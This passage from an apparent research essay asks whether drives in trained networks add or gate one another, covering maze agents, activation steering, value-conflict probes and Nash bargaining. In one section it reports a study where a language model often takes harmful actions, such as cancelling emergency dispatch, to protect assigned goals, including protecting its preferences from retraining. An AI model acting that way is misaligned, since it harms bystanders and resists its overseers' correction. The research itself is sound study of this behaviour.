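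In a harder test, they predicted each agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their main model, in which features add, had an error of 0.151, and a version with products of features had 0.161. The products may not explain this difference, because the version with products also had to ignore how training on one feature affects the value of another. An additive model with the same restriction did worse, at 0.177. When they counted only which of the two objects the agent chose, leaving out episodes where it reached neither, the restricted additive model was slightly better than the one with products, at 0.082 against 0.086. So these comparisons don't clearly favour either kind of model.

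The experiments show drives competing during training. When an agent's second goal shared a feature with its first, the agent came to value the shared feature more and the new feature less than it otherwise would have. In Brown and Young's model, training raises the values of a goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed total. If training on an earlier goal has already raised one value, the other rises less.

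A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose the total is 2, all values start at 0, and any shortfall is split equally between the current goal's two features:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, red already has a value of 1 when the red cross appears, so the shortfall is only 1 and the cross gets half of it. Reversing the order of training doubles the value of the cross. But none of these agents contains a gate, because each one adds the values of an object's colour and shape. One drive can therefore affect how another is learned even if the trained agent only adds them.

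Order had a fairly small effect overall. A model that ignored it had an error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the main model. Brown and Young used one type of network, and they trained each agent only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

### An agent that collects keys in order

A 2026 follow-up to the cheese-maze work found stronger signs of gating in an agent trained on Heist, a maze game in which coloured locks block the way to a gem. The agent has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order. The author trained a network with five convolutional layers, then put the three keys and the gem in the four arms of a maze without locks. The agent could go straight to any of them, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time.

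The author then added the same number to every activation in one layer. In the fourth convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent collect the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent still found its way around the maze, although with the largest changes it more often collected nothing.

Unlike the cheese network, this one had no separate channels for each target. When each key or the gem was placed in turn at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded to all four as the agent approached, with similar activation patterns over time but different average levels. So a researcher can't delete "the green-key drive" by removing a few channels, and it is harder to say what would count as one drive acting on another.

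Many of these channels had negative values in parts of the maze the agent had not yet visited. When the agent collected a key, the values around it rose toward zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. The author calls this spatial gating and suggests that the negative values suppress future goals until it is time to pursue them.

To test this, the author set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero. The agent went to the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. When the author shuffled the targets, the agent still avoided the arms whose activations were set to zero, whichever target they contained. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior.

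Setting the negative values to zero kept the agent away. This is the study's best causal evidence, because zero is within the activations' normal range. But it fits poorly with the idea that negative values suppress a goal, since removing the suppression should have attracted the agent. The negative values seem instead to mark places still worth visiting, which is another description the author gives. A negative value in a middle layer can make an action more likely, depending on the weights that follow.

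The clamping results are also possible without one drive gating another. Suppose the blue key, green key, red key and gem contribute 8.1, 5.4, 2.7 and 0 to the logits of the arms that contain them. The agent chooses the blue key 93% of the time. If an edit removes three arms from consideration, the agent always goes to the fourth because it is the only option left.

### Learned order or rivalry?

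These four fixed numbers also produce the whole sequence. Once the agent has the blue key, that key is no longer in the maze and contributes nothing. The agent then chooses the green key 93% of the time, and after that the red key 94% of the time. Each drive responds only to its own target, so this is an own-gated sum, and collecting keys in a consistent order isn't evidence that drives gate one another.

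To find a gate, we would have to measure the log-odds of green against red with and without the blue key in the maze. If each drive's contribution is fixed, the log-odds are 2.7 in both cases. If the blue key's presence holds back the green drive, the log-odds should rise when the blue key is removed.

The uniform offset might reveal a gate, or it might just push the agent in one direction. If the later layers were linear, adding a constant to every activation would shift each action's logit by its own fixed amount, which could favour one arm of the maze whatever it contained. The author varied where each target lay within its arm, but reports shuffling targets between arms only for the clamping test. Repeating the offset test with the targets shuffled between arms would show whether the agent follows the green key or a direction.

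The author suggests that later layers use the average activation as a measure of how far the agent has got. Raising it would then imitate a later stage, when the green key is the next target. This would be cross-gating, because the green key's influence would depend on whether the blue key was still there. However, lowering the activations should then imitate an early stage and favour the blue key, and it favoured the red key instead. In the second convolutional layer, raising the activations by just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time, and the author doesn't know why.

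The offset might instead make the network mistake one target for another. If the same channels represent a blue key and a green key at different levels, shifting every level could make later layers respond to one key as if it were the other. As with the cheese vector, the edit would then change what the network detects, not how its drives affect one another. The author also warns that the offset can push the network into states it doesn't normally reach, so the offset may not act through the mechanism that normally selects a target.

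Even if the blue key does hold back the green drive, the gate may be part of a learned procedure rather than competition between drives. The locks imposed the order during training, so the agent had no reason to weigh one key against another and may just have learned which key comes next.

Moving the blue key could distinguish these explanations. If the drives compete by strength, a nearby blue key should hold back the green drive more than a distant one, but distance shouldn't matter if the network only tracks the next step. Training another agent with the keys in a random order would test whether the gate depends on a fixed sequence. The existing results come from one small network, mostly at one point in its training, and the roles of individual channels shifted as training continued.

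## Do language models weigh conflicting values additively?

It is easier to test for gating in a language model than in a maze agent, because a researcher can describe any goal and any cost in words and pair them freely. But calling a model's values "additive" can mean three different things:

- The model's choices are additive if the log-odds of an option are a sum with one term for each consideration.
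- Its representations are additive if the activations with both considerations present equal the baseline activations plus one vector for each.
- Interventions have additive effects if two steering vectors together shift the log-odds by the sum of their separate shifts.

A language model's representation of values, its intermediate computation, and its final choice can each be additive without the others being additive. Suppose a middle layer stores the strength of a goal in one direction and the severity of a harm in another, so the representation is additive. If a later neuron multiplies the two and writes the product to the logits, the choice isn't additive. If another neuron then cancels the product's effect on the logits, the choice is additive again, even though the model still computes the product.

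### Scoring goals and harms separately

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, by Jaipersaud and Creager, tests whether Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct weighs conflicting values additively. In each conflict, the model can preserve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The 14 goals range from finishing a routine weekly report on time to preventing a hundred deaths. Two of them, serving American interests and protecting the model's harmlessness preferences from retraining, come from earlier safety tests. The 18 harms range from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die.

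The separate comparisons described earlier covered all 91 pairs of goals and 231 pairs of harms, counting four extra outcomes used as reference points. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of answers. Like Brown and Young's model of objects in mazes, it gives every item one score, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds that the first item is worse. A single scale described the comparisons well, with scores that matched the language model's answers for 99% of goal pairs and 98% of harm pairs. For pairs left out of the fit, the figures were 92.7% for goals and 96.0% for harms.

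In each conflict, the model chose between two outcomes labelled A and B. In one it does the harm and keeps its goal, and in the other it refuses and loses the goal. The logit margin is the logit of the harmful outcome's letter minus the logit of the other letter, which equals the log-odds of harm over refusal. Jaipersaud and Creager averaged the margin over five wordings of the question and over both orders of the options, which cancels any constant preference for one letter. If the model favours the harmful outcome by 2 and the letter A by 0.5, the two orders give margins of 2.5 and 1.5, which average to 2.

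### How well does a sum predict the choices?

The researchers compared the three-number additive model given earlier with simpler and more flexible models on conflicts withheld from the fit. In the table, R² is the share of the variance in those conflicts' margins that a model predicts.

| Model of the logit margin | R² on withheld conflicts |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | 0.234 |
| Harm severity only | 0.302 |
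| Importance and severity, added | 0.558 |
| The same, plus an offset for each category of harm | 0.590 |
| Importance and severity, plus their product | 0.592 |
| A separate effect for every goal and every harm, added | 0.810 |
| The same, plus one further interaction term | 0.888 |

The additive model did almost as well when the researchers left every conflict involving a particular goal (0.544) or harm (0.557) out of the fitting data, so it also works for goals and harms it wasn't fitted on.

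However, explaining over half the variance doesn't rule out gating. In the maze agent whose corner cue halves its cheese drive, the log-odds in the four conditions are 0, +2, −3 and −2. The best additive fit is off by only 0.25 in each condition and explains 98% of the variance. The stronger evidence for additivity is that including an importance × severity term raises R² by only 0.034, so a goal's pull doesn't depend much on how severe the harm is.

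### What accounts for the rest?

Most of what the three-number model misses is still additive, since giving every goal and every harm its own effect raises R² by 0.252 without any interaction. One likely reason is that the separate comparisons measure how bad it would be to lose a goal, which is slightly different from how much harm the goal would justify. Safety training may also have made the model avoid certain acts more than their severity scores suggest. Even if the scores measure the right thing, their effect on the margin could be curved, so that a step from 1 to 2 counts for more than a step from 2 to 3.

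The last model in the table gives each goal a second number, s, and each harm a second number, t, and adds s × t to the margin. This term allows some goals to make the language model more sensitive to particular harms. It accounts for about 41% of the variance that the additive effects left unexplained. Overfitting can't explain the improvement, because the test used withheld conflicts. Goals and harms seem to interact, though the interaction is much smaller than the additive part.

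A nonlinear function applied to the sum of the two effects can produce a similar interaction term without a gate. For example, if the goal contributes a and the harm contributes −b, squaring their sum gives a² − 2ab + b², where the middle term contains the product of a and b.

About 11% of the variance remains after that. Some of it could come from the choice of wordings, from errors in estimating 63 numbers from a limited set of conflicts, or from effects specific to particular pairs. For instance, letting one person die to prevent a hundred deaths allows a direct comparison of lives, which most other pairs don't.

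Some people have "protected values", such as human life, which they refuse to trade for any amount of money. A model might similarly refuse to deceive or coerce anyone, whatever the goal. Jaipersaud and Creager used the offsets for categories of harm to check whether any category's margins lay further toward refusal than its severity predicted. The small gain in R² suggests that no category is strongly protected in this way.

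But an offset is an additive term. If deception always subtracts 5 from the margin, an important enough goal can still outweigh it. A strictly protected value would make the goal's importance irrelevant, which is an interaction. Testing for this would require a separate slope for goal importance in each category. The model with s and t could capture such an effect, so protected harms might account for part of its improvement.

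### From a letter to an action

A model's preference between two letters might not predict what it does. To check, the researchers let the model choose a letter and then told it to call either a tool that carried out the harm or one that declined. They also inserted each letter themselves to see what the model did after a choice it would rarely make.

After the harmful letter, the model took the harmful action 98.1% of the time. After the refusing letter, it did so 3.4% of the time. If w is the probability of choosing the harmful letter, then

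probability of harmful action ≈ 0.034 + 0.947w

At the sampling temperature of 0.7, a margin of +1 gives w = 0.81 and a harmful action about 80% of the time.

Allowing the two rates to vary with the margin, the type of goal and the category of harm hardly improved the predictions. So once the letter was in the text, the strength of the original preference made little difference to the action. The model weighed the considerations roughly additively when choosing a letter, then almost always acted in line with that letter. However, the rates were so close to 0 and 1 that any remaining influence of the original considerations would be hard to detect.

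### The same conflict in a story or a mailbox

The researchers then placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios, with the model still choosing between two letters. The fitted relationship was

margin in the story = −7.53 + 1.10 × margin in the short prompt

The fictional context mostly subtracted a constant from the margin. If it had acted as a gate that weakened every consideration, the slope would have been well below 1. The same shift changes probabilities very unevenly. For a conflict with a margin of +5, the chance of harm falls from 99% to 12%, while for one with a margin of +10 it falls only from nearly 100% to 97%.

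The rank correlation between the two sets of margins was only 0.69, so the shift wasn't perfectly uniform. Context may interact with particular goals or harms. But each conflict had its own scenario, and details of the scenario could also have changed how important the goal or how severe the harm seemed.

The response format also affected how often the model chose harm. When it chose between two letters, the average probability of harm in these scenarios was 37.5%. It chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 73.8% of the time when it had to call a tool. In both the sentence and tool-call formats, the model either refused or took the harmful action in about 90% of responses, so the difference between them came mainly from choosing harm instead of refusing. The results don't show whether the tool format adds a constant push toward acting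 or reduces how much the harm counts, though either could explain the effect. Measuring logit margins for the tool calls across all the goals and harms would help distinguish these explanations.

In the last experiment, the model worked through a simulated mailbox:

| What the model knew at the start | Share of runs ending in harm |
|---|---|
| All the facts, and that only the harmful action would preserve the goal | 45.3% |
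| All the facts | 25.4% |
| Neither, until it found and read the messages | 2.8% |

In 84% of the runs behind the last figure, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused, so the figure doesn't show that its reluctance to do harm almost always won. Of the remaining runs, about one in six ended in the harmful action. A model that never reads about the conflict has no cue to trigger either consideration, so own-gating is enough to explain many of the runs that ended with neither outcome.

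All these results come from one model. It had learned how to weigh the goals, but the goals themselves were instructions in the prompt, not ones it had learned to pursue. Jaipersaud and Creager cite earlier work in which other models' first-token probabilities differed from their written answers, so the close match between letters and actions may not hold elsewhere.

### Values as positions on a shared axis

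Many different internal computations can produce an additive choice. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) looked inside language models for a representation in which conflicts between values have an additive structure. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. In one, a user asks for instructions for knocking down a wasp nest alone, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness. In most of the tests, the system prompt also stated which value should take priority. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two values, and the difference between the two scores was the outcome to predict.

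Their formula for a conflict between values i and j is

mᵢⱼ(x) = (λᵢ − λⱼ)ᵀ A h(x)

Here h(x) is the model's activation at one layer, and A reduces it to one or a few coordinates that all the values share. Each value has a fixed loading λ on those coordinates. A positive m predicts that the response will favour value i. With a single coordinate z(x), the formula becomes

mᵢⱼ(x) = (λᵢ − λⱼ) z(x)

Suppose harmlessness has a loading of 0.5, honesty 0.2 and helpfulness −0.7. On a request where z is 2, the margin for harmlessness over helpfulness is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The margin is 1.8 for honesty over helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness over honesty, which also add up to 2.4. On a request where z is −1, all three margins change sign and helpfulness ranks first.

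The loadings therefore don't give the model a fixed ranking of values, because although they stay the same across requests, the activation they multiply depends on the whole context. A warning about danger that doubled z would also double the margin between honesty and helpfulness, even though the warning concerns a different value. The formula therefore allows cross-gating even though it subtracts one value's term from another's.

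To test the structure, Che and Wu left out one pair of values at a time. They fitted a direction in activation space to each of the other pairs, found the axis those directions had most in common, and chose one loading per value to match the differences. They then used the loadings of the two values in the missing pair to make a prediction for that pair, without any labelled responses from it. They measured the predictions with AUROC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen response that broke the stated priority above one that followed it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

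The average AUROC for missing pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models from three families. For conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy, the predictions were nearly as good as those of a readout trained on the pair itself. They were weaker when two protective values, such as fairness and privacy, conflicted.

These results show that different conflicts share some structure, but AUROC measures only order. In one Qwen model, the loadings for honesty and privacy differed by only 0.007, yet the AUROC for that pair was 0.93. Multiplying the gap by a hundred would leave the ranking unchanged, so AUROC can't show whether the sizes of the margins add correctly. The activations also came from the whole response, so the readout could partly be detecting which value the finished text served.

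Separate readouts at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, reached 0.79 to 0.88 on three pairs, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier given only the text. They show that information about the outcome is present early, but because they used labelled responses from the target pair, they don't test whether a pair can be predicted from others.

### Steering along the predicted direction

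To see whether the directions affect behaviour, Che and Wu set the activation's component along a direction to a fixed positive or negative value at every token. They did this at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-7B for eight pairs and measured the swing in the outcome between the two settings:

| Direction | Average swing, in points |
|---|---|
| Composed from other pairs | 42.8 |
| Fitted to the same pair | 59.0 |
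| Random | 3.2 |

The composed directions shifted the outcome the right way on all eight pairs, so directions learned from other conflicts can influence a new one. But much of this effect wasn't specific to the values involved. Steering with a direction fitted to a different pair swung the outcome by more than 10 points in 86% of cases. The axis these directions share may mainly separate protecting people from doing what the user asks, which would explain why composition works best when the pair includes helpfulness or autonomy.

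Composition failed to predict the order of some protective values. The researchers used ten pairs of values to predict which value would rank higher in new pairs. They correctly placed non-manipulation above wellbeing in two Qwen models, but they got the order wrong for honesty and privacy and for fairness and privacy. Privacy and fairness each appeared in only one of the original pairs, so an error in a single comparison could misplace either value. Adding more pairs improved the prediction for honesty and privacy.

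More data may not be enough to capture the conflict between fairness and privacy. In Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, its direction was almost at right angles to the shared axis, so a single coordinate along that axis contained little information about the conflict, whatever the loadings. The representation would need at least one more dimension.

The steering results also don't show how the model normally resolves a conflict. Fixing z at one value removes the context's usual influence on it, and a gate could operate through that influence. Che and Wu likewise say that finding the model's own mechanism will take further causal tests.

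### When added interventions do add

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide some of the clearest evidence for additive effects. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers in the character of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and then asked whether a new statement was something it would say. They also steered the model toward the persona with an added vector. In their account, the vector changes how likely the persona is at the outset, and the examples supply evidence for it. In simplified form:

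log-odds of the persona's answer = baseline + a × steering strength + b × N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, a, b and α are fitted numbers, and α makes later examples count less. Across five personas, predictions on withheld data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

A model's behaviour can change suddenly without a gate when effects add in log-odds. Suppose the baseline is −6, the steering vector adds 3, and the examples add 4. The chance of the persona's answer is then 0.2% at baseline, 5% with the vector alone, 12% with the examples alone, and 73% with both. The interaction in log-odds is 1 + 3 + 2 − 6 = 0.

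However, a high correlation between probabilities can hide errors in the log-odds where the answer is already almost certain. The examples and the vector also push toward the same persona, so the result doesn't show how two competing drives combine.

### Adding several steering vectors

Combining vectors for different traits has worked less well. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for writing styles such as rhetorical questions, sarcasm and a formal tone. Other language models scored how strongly the text expressed each trait and how coherent it was, both from 0 to 100. With two vectors at once, the average trait score fell below its single-vector level under every method:

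| Method of combining | Qwen: fall in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: fall in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove overlap, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

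Subbiah and colleagues treat coherence scores below 75 as a problem, and only the equal-length methods avoided them. Even with those methods, one trait often dominated the other. In Qwen at layer 20, for example, the two traits scored 63.0 and 49.7. With four vectors in email-writing and summarisation tasks, most methods produced either no sign of the intended traits or their opposites.

Part of this loss comes from averaging, which gives each of two vectors half its strength and each of four a quarter. The text from the equal-length methods became more coherent as the researchers added traits, which fits a weaker push in each direction. But dilution can't explain the loss in methods that add vectors at full strength, where the text became much less coherent.

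*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes two other problems with adding vectors, one of which is cancellation. At one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45. If both have length 1, their sum has a component of 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each, so each trait gets only about half the intended push. The vectors for a casual tone and an empathetic tone had a similarity of +0.46, so adding them at the same length gives each trait about one and a half times the intended push.

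The other problem is that a longer vector can dominate a shorter one. Among a different set of traits, the longest vector was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If a vector of length 2.8 had a similarity of −0.45 with one of length 1, the sum's component along the shorter vector would be 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26, so adding both would steer the model away from the weaker trait.

Adding one steering vector to Llama-3.2-3B improved 93% of the targeted traits, which included empathy, humour and sycophancy. Adding two improved 42%, and adding three improved 29%. The strength of the vectors also matters. At an untuned default strength, adding two vectors to Qwen-2.5-7B cut coherence from 93.2 to 28.5 and lowered the average trait score from 1.72 to 1.16 out of 10, although the vectors were meant to raise it.

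Addition can work with a different set-up. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined a vector for the language of the answer with one for brevity in four models. They tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, then injected both at the settings that had worked best. The models could then, for instance, give short answers in German to questions in English. Combinations worked best when the vectors were nearly at right angles. Combining language and brevity became less reliable at later layers, where their vectors overlapped more.

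Subbiah and colleagues also tried tuned vectors at different layers, and the generated text became incoherent. They chose between only two layers, in the second half of Qwen and from the middle onward in Llama, while Kang and colleagues searched more widely. Two writing styles may also conflict in word choice more than a language and a length do. The existing results don't show which difference matters more.

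### Why added vectors need not have added effects

Two vectors add exactly at the layer where a researcher injects them, but later layers can make their joint effect larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose each vector alone raises a later neuron's input from 0 to 0.8, and both together raise it to 1.6. If the neuron outputs max(0, input − 1), each vector alone has no effect, but together they produce 0.6. If the neuron instead passes its input through up to a ceiling of 1, each vector alone produces 0.8 and together they produce 1, which is 0.6 less than the sum.

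For small vectors v₁ and v₂ and a smooth network, the interaction is approximately

interaction ≈ v₁ᵀ H v₂

H, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-odds with respect to the activation, describes how much adding one vector changes the effect of adding another. The interaction is zero for every pair of vectors only if H is zero, meaning that the later layers respond linearly. In that case, even overlapping vectors have additive effects. When H is not zero, vectors at right angles can interact, because a later neuron may take input from both and multiply the results.

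The formula also shows that vector strength matters, because halving both vectors halves their separate effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter. In the agent whose log-odds are 2c₁ − 3c₂ − c₁c₂, reducing both cues to a tenth of their normal strength gives separate effects of 0.2 and −0.3 and an interaction of only −0.01. A test with very weak vectors could therefore miss a real gate, even though weaker vectors avoid the distortions that very strong ones cause.

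### Does interference reveal a natural gate?

One steering vector can reduce the effect of another even if the model's own drives don't suppress each other. The cancellation between concise and expert tones may be an example. The researchers made the concise vector by contrasting very short answers with very long ones, and the expert vector by contrasting technical answers with simple ones. If technical answers also tend to be longer, the expert vector contains a push toward length that opposes the concise vector. The two pushes would then cancel by ordinary addition, as contributions of +2 and −2 to a logit do.

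Interference also depends on the layer at which the researcher intervenes. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the vectors for the same two tones could be nearly at right angles at one layer and strongly opposed at another. A conflict observed at one layer is therefore weak evidence about how the two tendencies interact across the whole network.

Better methods of combining vectors can also raise two traits together when plain addition can't. ORBIT rotates the activation toward all the target traits at once, without changing its length, and acts only on tokens that point away from at least one of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, it raised empathy from 6.75 to 8.75 and sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44, while simpler ways of combining rotations left sycophancy almost unchanged. The failure of the simpler methods therefore didn't show that empathy suppresses sycophancy. ORBIT's rule for choosing tokens is a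 gate, but researchers wrote that rule, so ORBIT's success isn't evidence that the model has a gate of its own.

Evidence for a natural gate has to come from ordinary inputs, as it did when a familiar name switched off some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features. The maze vectors combined roughly additively, but this doesn't show that the agent's drives normally add.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to a natural test, because it studies how models respond to two user attributes at once. A sum of two terms, one for each attribute, fitted the internal representation in all 15 combinations of model and attribute pair. The combined effect on behaviour was usually smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For every extra point the sum predicted, the observed effect rose by only 0.39 to 0.49 points in the three models tested.

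Errors in the predicted sums could flatten that relationship, but they wouldn't by themselves explain why 68% to 85% of the samples fell below the additive prediction. The shortfall could come from a gate between the two attributes or a ceiling on how much any attribute can change the response. Repeating the comparison in log-odds, with weaker cues for both attributes, would help distinguish between these explanations.

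## Is gating more than a sum whose weights change?

The gates found in trained networks all feed into an addition, so gating is only a weighted sum whose weights change from one input to the next. But that description has almost no content unless something limits how the weights can change.

### The case that it is only a sum

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies one reading of the residual stream by a number, which we can call a weight. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) point out in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that ordinary neural networks already combine their learned features linearly in the last layer.

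A neuron with a threshold also computes a sum whose weights change. The neuron max(0, c − 2s) gives the cheese cue c a weight of 1 and the corner cue s a weight of −2 when c is greater than 2s, and gives both a weight of 0 otherwise. It is therefore linear on each side of the line c = 2s. In a layer of such neurons, each neuron has its own line. The same neurons are active throughout each region between the lines, so the layer's output is linear there. Twenty neurons divide the plane of two cues into at most 211 regions. A ReLU network is a collection of weighted sums, and the region containing the input determines which one applies.

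### Why this description excludes nothing

If the weights can change with the maze in any way, a weighted sum of a cheese drive and a corner drive can reproduce any rule for when the agent turns toward the cheese. Suppose the cheese drive adds 2 to the log-odds of that turn and the corner drive subtracts 3, and let f(x) be the log-odds the rule gives in maze x. With a weight of f(x)/2 on the cheese drive and 0 on the corner drive, the weighted sum is exactly f(x). This works even for an agent that turns toward the cheese only in mazes with a prime number of squares.

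The weights aren't unique either. Log-odds of −2 could come from halving the cheese drive, strengthening the corner drive, or doubling both drives (4 − 6).

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, ran into this problem when they tried to build networks that people could understand. They started from linear regression, where each coefficient shows what one input contributes, and then let the coefficients depend on the input:

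f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx

Without further constraints, they note, this model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret.

Lobet and Chiaromonte trained networks to classify artificial pictures of shapes using an exact weighted sum over the pixels, with another part of the network computing the weights for each picture. One version, which computed the weights with a simple layer of neurons, classified the pictures accurately, but its weights picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. Versions that had to build up the weights as a spatially organised image picked out the shapes much better. Lobet and Chiaromonte think the simple version formed its prediction early and then produced weights that made the sum match it.

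The same could happen with drives. Suppose one part of an agent chooses the corner because of the maze's layout, and a later part gives the cheese drive a weight of 0.1 and the corner drive a weight of 1. The sum would be exact, but the weights would only implement a choice the agent had already made. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) similarly warns that explicit contribution terms can encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions among features.

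### Limits that give the sum content

A weighted-sum model is testable if there are results it can't fit. If n cues can each be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ conditions. The table shows how many numbers each model needs to specify the log-odds in every condition.

| Model | Two cues | Ten cues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight sum | 1 | 1 |
| Own-gated sum | 3 | 11 |
| Cross-gated sum in which only pairs of cues interact | 4 | 56 |
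| Cross-gated sum with no limit | 4 | 1,024 |

With ten cues, a researcher could fit the own-gated sum to 11 well-chosen conditions and test it on the other 1,013. The unlimited cross-gated sum can fit all 1,024, so no result could refute it. With two cues, even the pairwise version can fit any four log-odds, so the four conditions at the fork can't test cross-gating, though they can refute own-gating. The goal-and-harm experiment avoided this problem by describing the interaction in 252 conflicts with a single product term, which could have failed on the withheld conflicts.

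Another possible limit is to forbid negative weights. If every drive gives action A a higher logit than action B, no non-negative weights can put B above A. The limit also rules out some rankings when the drives disagree. With the earlier drives, whose logits are (3, 2, −2) and (−2, 2, 3), the middle action falls below the first only if the first drive's weight is more than four times the second's, and below the third only if the second drive's weight is more than four times the first's. Both conditions can't hold at once, so the middle action can never come last. If an agent did rank it last, some gate must have reversed a drive, or another drive must have contributed.

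Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola chose a different limit. They wanted the coefficients to change little between similar inputs, so that each would show how sensitive the output is to its feature. In the simplest case, where the features are the inputs themselves, their training penalised the size of

∇f(x) − θ(x)

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. Suppose the cues in the halving agent can vary in strength, and we write its log-odds, 2c₁ − 3c₂ − c₁c₂, as a sum with weights 2 − c₂ and −3. With both cues at 1, the weight of −3 suggests that raising the corner cue by 0.1 would lower the log-odds by 0.3. They would really fall by 0.4, because the cheese drive would also weaken. The penalty detects that mismatch.

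The penalty would be zero for the threshold neuron, though, because the neuron's weights match its slopes exactly on each side of the line c = 2s. It would therefore not detect that the corner cue can silence the cheese drive. Stable weights make a network easier to interpret near one input, but they don't rule out gating between distant inputs.

Experiments can therefore refute an own-gated sum. But if the weights can depend on everything, including any relevant history, the additive description would fit even an agent whose drives bargained with each other.

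### What bargaining is

In bargaining, the outcome depends partly on what each party would get if they failed to agree.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the standard account. Two people can reach various agreements, each of which gives them utilities u₁ and u₂. They can also agree to a lottery between agreements, so the set of feasible outcomes is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. If they don't agree, they get their fallbacks, d₁ and d₂. Nash looked for a rule that met four conditions:

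- No feasible outcome is better for both people than the one the rule selects.
- Removing outcomes that the rule didn't select makes no difference.
- If the situation is symmetrical, both people gain equally.
- The units used to measure each person's utility don't matter.

Only one rule meets all four. It selects the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two gains:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

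In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so maximising total utility would leave it with Bill.

A weighted total can reproduce the trade. If we multiply Bill's utilities by 5 and Jack's by 12, the ball is worth 10 to Bill and 12 to Jack, so it goes to Jack. Giving every other object to the person with the higher weighted value reproduces the rest of the trade.

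These weights are inversely proportional to the gains. Matveenko's *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution* states the general result, which builds on work by Lloyd Shapley. For some set of weights, Nash's outcome both maximises the weighted sum and makes the weighted gains equal. Here the weighted gains are 5 × 12 and 12 × 5, both equal to 60.

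Now suppose another trader would offer Bill a deal worth 6 if the talks with Jack failed. Bill never accepts that deal, and the objects and their values haven't changed, but he now keeps the ball because (14 − 6) × 4 = 32 is more than (12 − 6) × 5 = 30.

### Why some weighted sum always fits

On a convex set, every efficient outcome, meaning one that no other feasible outcome improves on for both parties, maximises some weighted sum. On a graph of u₁ against u₂, the points that are better for both parties lie above and to the right of the efficient outcome, and none of them is feasible. Because the feasible set is convex, we can draw a straight line through the outcome that separates the set from those better points. The line's equation is

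λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ = constant

Neither weight is negative, and every feasible outcome lies on the line or below it. The efficient outcome therefore maximises λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂.

Nash's proof uses such a line. Nash rescales the utilities so that the largest product of gains is at (1, 1), with the fallbacks at zero. If some feasible outcome (1 + a, 1 + b) had a total above 2, then a + b would be positive. Moving a small fraction t of the way toward it would give a product of 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab, which is more than 1 when t is small enough. That contradicts 1 being the largest product, so (1, 1) must also have the largest total.

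Without convexity, Nash bargaining can select a compromise that no weighted sum of utilities would. Suppose the only outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and no lotteries are possible. If the weights sum to one, the compromise (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4, and at least one of the extremes scores 0.5 or more. With fallbacks of zero, Nash's rule selects the compromise because its product is 0.16 and the others' products are 0. If the parties can toss a coin between the extremes, they get (0.5, 0.5) on average. Nash's rule then selects the coin toss, and a sum with equal weights can too. An agent can produce such mixtures if it samples its actions, but not if it always takes the highest-scoring one.

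### A worked example with two drives

Suppose an agent can choose among many plans. Let u₁ measure how well a plan serves the cheese drive and u₂ how well it serves the corner drive. The best plans lie on the quarter-circle u₁² + u₂² = 1, and every point inside it is also feasible.

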